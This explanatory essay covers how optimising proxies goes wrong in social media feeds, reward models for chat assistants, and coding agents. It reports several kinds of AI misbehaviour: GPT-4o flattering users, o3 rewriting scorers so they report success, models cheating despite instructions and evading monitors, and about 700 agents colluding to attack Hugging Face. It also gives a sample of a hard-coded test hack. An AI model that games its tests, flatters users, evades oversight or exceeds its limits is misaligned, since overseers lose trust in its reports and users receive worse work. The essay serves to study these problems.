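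Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms check their rankings by surveying people about how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish, and the platform should rely less on engagement. Like a school test with no consequences, a survey that doesn't affect the ranking gives content creators no reason to manipulate the answers.

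Another option is to track whether users return. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of their Twitter study, point to a recommender by Agarwal and colleagues that uses return visits to judge whether earlier recommendations served users' reflective preferences. This makes sense in the two-system model, where system 2 decides whether to open the app. But the user in the table opens it just as readily when a visit is worth 1 as when it is worth 10, so return visits wouldn't reveal a drop in value until the user was about to quit. Among many users with different alternatives, some would leave earlier, which would make the measure more informative. People may also return out of habit, simply because they used the app the day before, which makes the measure less reliable.

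Users can try to correct the feed themselves with controls such as "Show less" buttons, but studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that people often still struggle to get the recommendations they want. Time limits worked in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, yet few people use those already on phones and platforms, partly because companies bury them in settings menus. Most of these tools also let users override a limit immediately. A short delay might help by giving the temptation time to pass. Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to delays of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and are still analysing which works best.

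Reminders to take a break should help most where content is most moreish. In the two-system model, a reminder is an item with no value and no moreishness that leaves the user's appetite unchanged. Suppose one item in ten, on average, is a reminder. When p is 0.9, the reminders shorten a visit from 14 items to about 10 and raise the benefit from 1 to about 5. When p is 0, they lower the benefit from 10 to 9.4.

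Recent trials have changed the ranking. Piccardi and colleagues moved tweets that were hostile to political opponents further down people's feeds on X, and people liked and shared posts as much as before. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month trial of a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to the most prolific users. The trial covered about 20 million posts. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much. The finding about enjoyment is more useful, because demoting toxic posts was bound to reduce how many people saw.

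*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a larger trial of 9,386 people over six months, during and after the 2024 US election. A browser extension either re-ordered their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds using one of five alternative rankings or left the platform's own ranking in place. The researchers present the trial as evidence that a feed can reduce polarisation without losing engagement.

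If those results hold up, platforms could improve their feeds without losing much themselves. But in a trial that re-orders feeds through a browser extension, people who post have no reason to write for the new ranking, whereas they would if a platform adopted it.

### Courts and legislators

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, was the first of thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction to reach trial. Damages make addictive design more expensive, but they leave open what a platform's feed should maximise instead. The European Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act.

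New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 prohibits platforms from showing algorithmically curated feeds to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent. If teenagers' feeds resemble those in the Twitter audit, a chronological feed would show them somewhat less anger and hostility. However, the adults in the audit liked the chronological feed slightly less overall, and such a feed can still be hard to stop using.

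Any rule against addictive design has to distinguish it from design that people enjoy, since both make visits longer. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking what users would choose in advance. They would call a feature addictive if it makes people want to restrict their future use, and entertaining if it makes them want to allow themselves more. They call for more research on this distinction and for platforms to give independent researchers access to the data it would require.

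## Chat assistants trained on user approval

Users of chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as soon as they have read it, and developers use judgements like these to train the assistant. The distant goal is for answers to be accurate and to help the people who act on them. Whether an answer did so may take weeks to become clear, and the developer rarely finds out. Unlike a feed's ranking algorithm, which can only choose among posts that other people have written, a chat assistant writes its own answers, so training it for approval changes what it tells people.

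### From comparisons to a reward

Developers start with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. Given a question, it produces each possible answer with some probability, so it is a policy in the sense used earlier. People then compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. Training involves far more answers than people could judge, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer y a score r(y), and predicts that

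probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The penalty for each real choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty over all the comparisons.

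The reward model then supplies the reward signal for the assistant. In reinforcement learning, the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Best-of-n sampling does not change the assistant. The assistant produces n answers to each question, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

Suppose 60% of people prefer a flattering answer to a frank one. The reward model fits their choices best if it scores the flattering answer about 0.41 points higher, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40. An assistant that maximises this score will give the flattering answer every time, although 40% of people preferred the frank one.

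### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), as the true scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

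They measured the amount of optimisation by how far it had moved the assistant from its starting point. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability after optimisation, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers. If optimisation raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 50% and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is 0.5 × log 5 + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. For best-of-n sampling, it depends only on n:

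KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the true score under best-of-n sampling follows

true score = d(α − βd)

The starting model's average score is zero. α is the rate at which the score first improves, and β determines how quickly the improvement turns into a loss. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True score |
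|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 15.99 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The true score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the answer the reward model scores highest out of about 150, and falls back to zero at d = 4. The reward model fails the same-optimum standard because the answer it scores highest is not the best one. But it passes the net-improvement standard anywhere before d = 4, which would take 24 million answers to a single question to reach. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions were still accurate when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

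Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), and needed a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement. A KL divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too large or too small for another.

Random error in the reward model explains only part of this. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above the mean will then, on average, have a true quality only 2 points above the mean. But a higher score still predicts a better answer, so this kind of noise would never make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

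Larger reward models and more comparisons raised true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger assistant gained less from optimisation because it started better, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller assistant's.

### Later tests of the curve

Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly from people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also overoptimise, and that the curve for reinforcement learning fits them too. As a stand-in for a true score, the study used how often GPT-4, another language model, preferred the assistant's answers. A curve of the best-of-n form fitted about equally well, so the existence of a peak is more certain than the exact shape of the curve around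 it.

The decline does not always occur. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated small simulated worlds, such as grids and mazes of random connections, each with a true reward and a series of increasingly inaccurate proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. That percentage depends on how they generated the worlds, so it is not an estimate for chat assistants.

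The 2022 study did not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Their theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution. The assistant's performance is limited both by how far it can move from the starting model (K) and by the number of comparisons (M). Comparisons give no information about answers that nobody compared. A developer should therefore let K grow in step with log M. More data helps slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the limit set by the comparisons by only 41%.

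Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of people. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable score, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model with noisy labels, however, log M fitted marginally better than the square root of M. They left tests with human preferences and with actual training of the assistant to future work. Like Gao and colleagues, they measured how far a reward model departs from its source of labels and did not address whether the labels were right.

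### Staying close to the starting model

Developers commonly slow the decline with a KL penalty. Instead of maximising the reward alone, the assistant maximises

reward − λ × KL

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ). Suppose the starting model gives the flattering answer 10% of the time and the frank one 90%, and the reward model scores the flattering one 0.41 points higher. With λ = 1, the share of flattering answers rises to 14%. With λ = 0.5 it rises to 20%, and with λ = 0.1 to about 86%.

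The penalty relies on the starting model behaving acceptably and on the reward model being more reliable near it. It applies equally to good and bad changes, so a penalty strong enough to prevent flattery would also prevent an equally large improvement in accuracy. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training earlier, but they warn that this may depend on their settings.

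Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out when staying close to the starting policy protects the true reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated over the situations and actions that the starting policy produces. In traffic, for example, higher average speeds usually go with shorter journey times. But when they trained self-driving cars in a simulator to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads, which let traffic on the motorway move freely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation among ordinary drivers did not predict its effect.

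If both gains are in standard deviations under the starting policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of how far the policy has moved. If the proxy gain is 1.5 and χ² is 4, the true gain is at least 0.375 when the correlation is 0.8, but at a correlation of 0.5 the formula guarantees only that the loss is no greater than 0.46. The result leads to a penalty proportional to √χ² rather than to KL divergence.

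For a chat assistant, χ² is the sum of π(y)²/π₀(y) over all answers, minus 1. It penalises a shift to very unusual answers much more heavily than KL divergence does. Raising flattering answers from 10% to 50% gives a KL divergence of 0.51 and a √χ² of 1.33. Raising some string of nonsense from one in a million to 10% gives a KL divergence of 1.06 and a √χ² of 100, which are about 2 and 75 times as large. The χ² penalty therefore strongly discourages nonsense that happens to score well, but only weakly discourages flattery, because the starting model already produces it.

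The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies take in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting policy in its actions, yet the patient's blood glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are the same when an assistant gives a single answer and the conversation ends, but they can differ in longer conversations or when the assistant uses tools.

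The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | 16.94 |
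| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | not tested |

Both penalties prevented the disastrous results of optimising the proxy alone. The occupancy penalty made a large difference for glucose, but in chat its advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. In the pandemic simulation, where the policy decided how strict a lockdown should be, every penalised policy did far worse than one trained on the true reward. The proxy there left out the political damage from some decisions, and the penalties kept training too close to a mediocre starting policy to reach a much better one.

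The results probably overstate how well both penalties work. The table reports each penalty at the best of several strengths, which the researchers could identify only by measuring the true reward. Their theory suggests a strength, but using it requires an estimate of ρ, which also takes some measurements of the true reward. In the chat experiment, the "true" reward was itself a larger reward model. The researchers didn't train on it directly because they found that an assistant could exploit it too.

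### Stopping early and combining reward models

A developer who could measure true quality at regular intervals could stop training when it peaked. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for when nobody can measure it. The rule requires an upper limit on how much the true reward can differ from the proxy, measured as the angle between the directions in which each rises fastest. If that angle is at most θ degrees, a change in behaviour is certain to raise the true reward only when its direction is less than 90 − θ degrees from the one in which the proxy rises fastest.

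The rule works well in Neth's example of happiness x and beauty y. The proxy, x, points along the x-axis, and true utility, x + y, points 45 degrees away from it, so the optimiser may continue while its direction is within 45 degrees of the x-axis. On the run from (3, 3), it moves parallel to the x-axis until it has used up the budget, then turns 56 degrees away as it starts cutting y. The rule stops it at that turn, where utility is highest. A supervisor who wrongly believed the directions of the proxy and true utility were at most 20 degrees apart would let it continue until utility had fallen from 6.58 to about 6.29.

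In the simulated worlds, the rule prevented the decline every time. However, it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, because it has to allow for the worst true reward within the limit. The worlds were also small enough to compute the best policies exactly. Nobody has a reliable limit on the angle for a chat assistant, and estimating one would require information about the true reward.

An ensemble is a group of reward models that developers train separately on the same kind of comparisons. The assistant's reward might be the lowest score that any of them gives. Suppose three reward models score a piece of nonsense at 5, 1 and 0.5, and a good answer at 2, 2.2 and 1.9. The first model alone would prefer the nonsense, but the ensemble gives it 0.5 and the good answer 1.9. This method relies on the models making different mistakes. If they have all learned that people like flattery, they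 might score a flattering answer at 3, 2.9 and 3.1, and its reward of 2.9 would beat the good answer's 1.9. The title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues cite, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model to the kinds of answers the assistant now gives. Gao and colleagues calculate that refitting it k times adds βd log k to the final true score under reinforcement learning. With β = 0.25 and d = 2, refitting it four times would add about 0.69. The calculation assumes that each round starts with the same α and β, an assumption they did not test.

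New comparisons correct a reward model that has misjudged what people prefer, but they do not help if people prefer the wrong answers. The penalties, the stopping rule and ensembles do not help in that case either if the developer treats people's ratings as the true reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model exploits quirks in the people judging its answers instead of improving the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

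OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

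For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer three points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the total weight, the frank answer scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points higher overall. At 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points higher.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. The small share of users who were given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

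The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on user approval. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If training increases approval by making the model more flattering, a test of approval will show an improvement.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was fast compared with the Texas ratings, and the company could reverse the change completely because it still had the old model. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each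 week, so the flattery could have reached a great many of them in a few days. Whether the correction was timely depends on how much harm the flattery did in those days, which neither account estimates.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible but preliminary. The company describes it as an early assessment, says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and gives no results for the same update without the thumbs data. The first of the two accounts emphasises too much attention to short-term feedback, while the second emphasises a combination of changes. Both are compatible with the calculation above, in which the thumbs data does no harm until it gets too much weight.

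OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to the goal than an immediate thumbs-up, but a user may be satisfied for months with an assistant that agrees with them. The accounts describe these plans but give no measurements of sycophancy before or after the changes, so they are not evidence that the changes worked.

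### Ratings after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that the usual training rewards answers that please users now but disappoint them later, because people rate an answer before they know its consequences. They have to predict whether it will help them, and the answer itself can make that prediction too optimistic. Marklund and colleagues showed that a reward learned from people who look ahead can confuse means with ends even if their predictions are right. Chat assistants add a further problem because they can influence the predictions.

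Liang and colleagues therefore let raters see the consequences before giving their ratings. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could harm people, so a language model simulates them. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer who can buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot can see all the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. One customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C have 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but there is no information about its resolution. A chatbot trained in the usual way told the customer that option B had 8K resolution, and the customer chose it.

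The researchers could calculate each customer's true utility. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product without the required feature is worth −1. Otherwise, utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so option C is worth 1 and option A about 0.77.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and compared the service of two chatbots. It chose between them straight after the conversation in the ordinary version, and after the simulated outcome showed whether the product it had bought met its requirement in the version with hindsight. The researchers then trained smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 such comparisons.

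As ordinary training of Llama-2-7B went on, the average satisfaction rating rose and true utility fell. By the end, the rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility was −0.71, so customers would have been much better off buying nothing. Training with hindsight led to a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, each of whom used one version to help choose a product. The participants rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, then rated the chatbot again and decided whether to keep the product.

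| | Ordinary training | Training with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people rated the misleading chatbot as highly as the more honest one until they learned what they had bought, so a thumbs-up button would not have exposed the problem. The experiment used ten shopping scenarios with fictional purchases, so it shows that immediate approval can hide a large loss, but not how often this happens with commercial assistants.

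Liang and colleagues also checked whether the chatbots had become more sycophantic in general, using a benchmark that measures how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences. Llama-3-8B scored 0.685 before this training, 0.700 after ordinary training and 0.667 after training with hindsight. The differences are in the expected direction but small, so learning to mislead shoppers did not make the model much more sycophantic in general.

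The method depends partly on the simulation's accuracy. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with Llama-2-7B, the model they were training, true utility after training fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71. They argue that errors in the simulation matter less than errors in people's predictions because the chatbot's claims can't influence the simulation's errors, as long as the simulator doesn't see the conversation. For example, a chatbot that fools a customer by describing a television as 8K can't change what the simulator reports after the purchase.

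This removes the reward for misleading the customer, but a chatbot could still exploit errors in the simulator. If the simulator overestimated the battery life of one brand of laptop, a chatbot could earn more reward by recommending that brand, even though it would gain nothing by misdescribing it. Such errors were unlikely in the shopping experiment because the simulator could look up each product's features in a table, but there is no such table for advice about a career or an illness.

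The simulation also has to give the rater enough information. One chatbot trained with hindsight told a customer shopping for a dishwasher that only the $950 model had adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The customer bought the more expensive one, for a utility of about 0.81 instead of 1. During training, the rater had learned only whether the chosen product was suitable, so the chatbot wasn't penalised for hiding a cheaper alternative. In simulations where raters received full information about the products, training brought satisfaction and true utility closer together.

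Finally, the simulation has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that the effect of everything after N steps on the comparison between two outcomes is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. Looking further ahead therefore helps in principle, but the proof assumes the simulated steps are correct, and a language model's predictions are likely to get worse the further ahead they go. The researchers acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. A shop could at least compare simulated outcomes with the products customers return.

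## Coding agents that pass the test and fail the task

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and see the results. Developers can train one without human raters, because a computer can run the program it writes and check the output. The agent then has no rater to flatter, and its reward depends on a test suite, which is a list of inputs paired with the outputs a correct program should give.

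The developer sets a task, such as fixing a bug, and lets the agent make several attempts. The computer runs the test suite on each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A learning algorithm then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. The distant goal is software that works for the people who use it, including in situations that nobody thought to test. The test suite is a proxy for that goal, and a program can pass every test without working.

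### Four tests for a leap year

Suppose the task is to write a function that works out whether a year is a leap year. The test suite checks four years: 1996 and 2000, which are leap years, and 1900 and 2023, which are not. An agent could write this:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year in (1996, 2000)
```

The function passes all four tests because it contains the expected answers. It computes nothing, and it is wrong about 2024. Compare a programmer who remembers that every fourth year is a leap year but forgets that most century years are exceptions:

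```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

This version fails the test for 1900, although it is far more useful.

| Function | Tests passed | Wrong answers for 1901 to 2300 |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the expected answers | 4 of 4 | 95 |
| Every fourth year | 3 of 4 | 3 |
| Correct rule | 4 of 4 | 0 |

If only a perfect score earns the reward, an honest attempt with a mistake in it earns nothing, while a program that just lists the expected answers earns as much as one that implements the correct rule. The reward fails the same-optimum standard because a useless program can earn the maximum. Adding tests makes the list longer, but the program that uses it still earns full reward. Hiding the tests works better, since an agent can't list answers it has never seen, but only as long as the agent can't find the hidden tests or access the scoring program.

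### Why hard tasks favour hacking

When several programs get the same score, the one an agent learns to write depends on how often each kind of attempt succeeds. Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts are hacks, a hack always passes, and each round of training makes the agent copy the previous round's mix of passing attempts.

| Honest attempts that pass | Hacks at the start | After one round | After four rounds |
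|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 1% | 4.8% | 86% |
| 0% | 1% | 100% | 100% |

On an easy task, honest attempts get nearly as much reward as hacks, so training barely changes the ratio of hacks to honest attempts. On a hard task, that ratio grows fivefold every round. If the task is impossible, perhaps because someone set it up incorrectly, every attempt that passes is a hack.

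The table leaves out that real algorithms change the agent more gradually and that honest attempts also improve with training. An agent whose skill improves quickly enough may never rely on hacks. An agent that never tries a hack can't learn one, just as the rat in the maze could not learn about an arm it never entered. But the calculation suggests looking for hacks in tasks at or beyond the limit of what the agent can do.

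### How often agents cheat

METR, a research organisation that measures AI models' abilities, tested OpenAI's o3 on two sets of tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, or at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

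In one case, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a numerical calculation. The code it wrote looked up the answer that the scoring program had already computed and stopped that program from timing it properly. In another, o3 replaced the part of the scorer that checks answers with code that always reported success. Both cases go further than listing expected answers because they interfere with the scorer, which is reward tampering.

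RE-Bench tasks are harder than HCAST tasks, which fits the calculation above, but METR mentions two other possible reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench, the model could read the whole scoring function, which makes a loophole easier to find and may also prompt the model to use one. METR also ran the two sets with different supporting software.

METR found the hacks in two ways. On RE-Bench, staff looked for suspiciously high scores and then read the transcripts. HCAST scores can't go above 1, so METR instead had another model read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones for people to review. To compare the methods, METR tried both on the same RE-Bench runs of an older model. It found three hacks by checking high scores and four by checking flagged transcripts, including two found both ways. If each method misses hacks independently of the other, the standard estimate of the total is 3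 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five METR found. The sample is tiny, but METR agrees that its counts may be much too low.

Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain most of these hacks. After o3 had planned one of them, METR asked it ten times whether the plan respected the user's intention, and it said no every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably said yes. METR also added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still planned a hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of the 20 runs.

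People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score highly, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. This makes people look slightly more honest than they were, because they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

Later models still cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules about what they may do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model tested tried to break the rules in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because it relied on a model to detect the cheating.

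AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that how developers train a model matters a great deal. It also found that asking models about their own cheating is a poor check, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works.

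The rates climb when tasks get very hard. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the assessment found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried to hack one programming task in about 80% of attempts once the task was hard enough. The figures of 0.7%, 14.1% and 80% come from different tasks, rules and ways of detecting hacks, so a single rate for a model means little without a description of the tasks, and the three figures can't show whether cheating has become more common since 2025.

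### One model, three time horizons

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. If the horizon is two hours, the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests.

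If the model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails three, its success rate depends on how the four cheated tasks are scored.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 3 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 3 of 6 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
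| Counts as success | 7 of 10 | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That is the right choice for a customer who wants working software, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it. Leaving those runs out removes most of the evidence about long tasks, of which METR has few. It also assumes that the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when stuck. Counting cheating as success measures only the ability to get a passing score.

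METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other evidence, including test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, but METR writes that the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Punishing the hacks that a monitor catches

A developer might have a second model read each attempt and withhold the reward when it detects a hack. METR warned in 2025 that this could teach agents to hack in ways the second model misses.

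The earlier calculation shows how a monitor can eliminate blatant hacks while subtle ones spread. Suppose honest attempts pass 20% of the time. At the start, 1% of attempts are blatant hacks, of which the monitor catches 95%, and 0.1% are subtle hacks, of which it catches 20%. Only 5% of blatant hacks earn a reward, compared with 20% of honest attempts, so blatant hacks die out. But 80% of subtle hacks earn a reward, so the ratio of subtle hacks to honest attempts quadruples each round.

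| | Start | After two rounds | After six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that are hacks | 1.1% | 1.7% | 81% |
| Attempts that the monitor catches | 1.0% | 0.4% | 16% |

After two rounds, the rate of hacks the developer detects has fallen by more than half, but the true rate has risen by half. The monitor is now part of the proxy being optimised. METR cites experiments in which strong optimisation against a monitor led models to evade it, though it would like to see more such experiments.

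METR would rather have the developer use the monitor to find a loophole and then close it in the scoring program. The hack then no longer earns reward, so the agent gains nothing by disguising it. This is slower, because someone has to understand and repair each fault, and it doesn't help with tasks that no program can score reliably.

The same reasoning led METR to take some reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour, because a company that notices and reports overt cheating would probably notice worse things too. If a later model cheated much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A low rate of cheating is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer has a reliable check that it kept out of training. In Texas, a second exam with no consequences for schools could expose inflated scores in the same way.

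### Permitting the hack in the training prompt

Reward hacking in training may also change how a model behaves in situations unrelated to tests. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models trained in ways that led them to exploit coding tests also misbehaved in other ways, but did so less when the training prompt had presented the exploit as acceptable.

The wording of the training prompt could matter because a reward strengthens whatever led to the action. If the prompt asks for a general solution and forbids hard-coding the expected answers, an agent that hard-codes them anyway and earns the reward has been disobedient and deceptive, and training may strengthen those tendencies along with the hard-coding. If the prompt asks only for the tests to pass, by any method, an agent that writes the same code for the same reward has done as it was told, so training is less likely to strengthen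 disobedience.

This technique is called inoculation prompting. It doesn't make the test suite a better proxy, and agents may keep hacking throughout training. The hope is that they stop when an ordinary user asks for working software without giving permission to hack. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, suggests testing this by removing the permission and counting the hacks that remain. The essay argues that the technique allows an agent with good motives to earn nearly as much reward in training as one with bad motives, and that it could be very useful even if it works imperfectly.

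The permission has to be given during training. METR added its instructions after o3 had learned its habits, and telling it not to cheat at that point had almost no effect.

Anthropic's result is good evidence that the spread can happen and that wording can reduce it. Because Anthropic set up the training to study this effect, the result doesn't show how often the spread happens in ordinary training. That depends on how many of the training tasks an agent can hack and whether it finds the hacks by itself.

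### What the agents at Hugging Face were looking for

In July 2026, OpenAI was running many agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why they did it.

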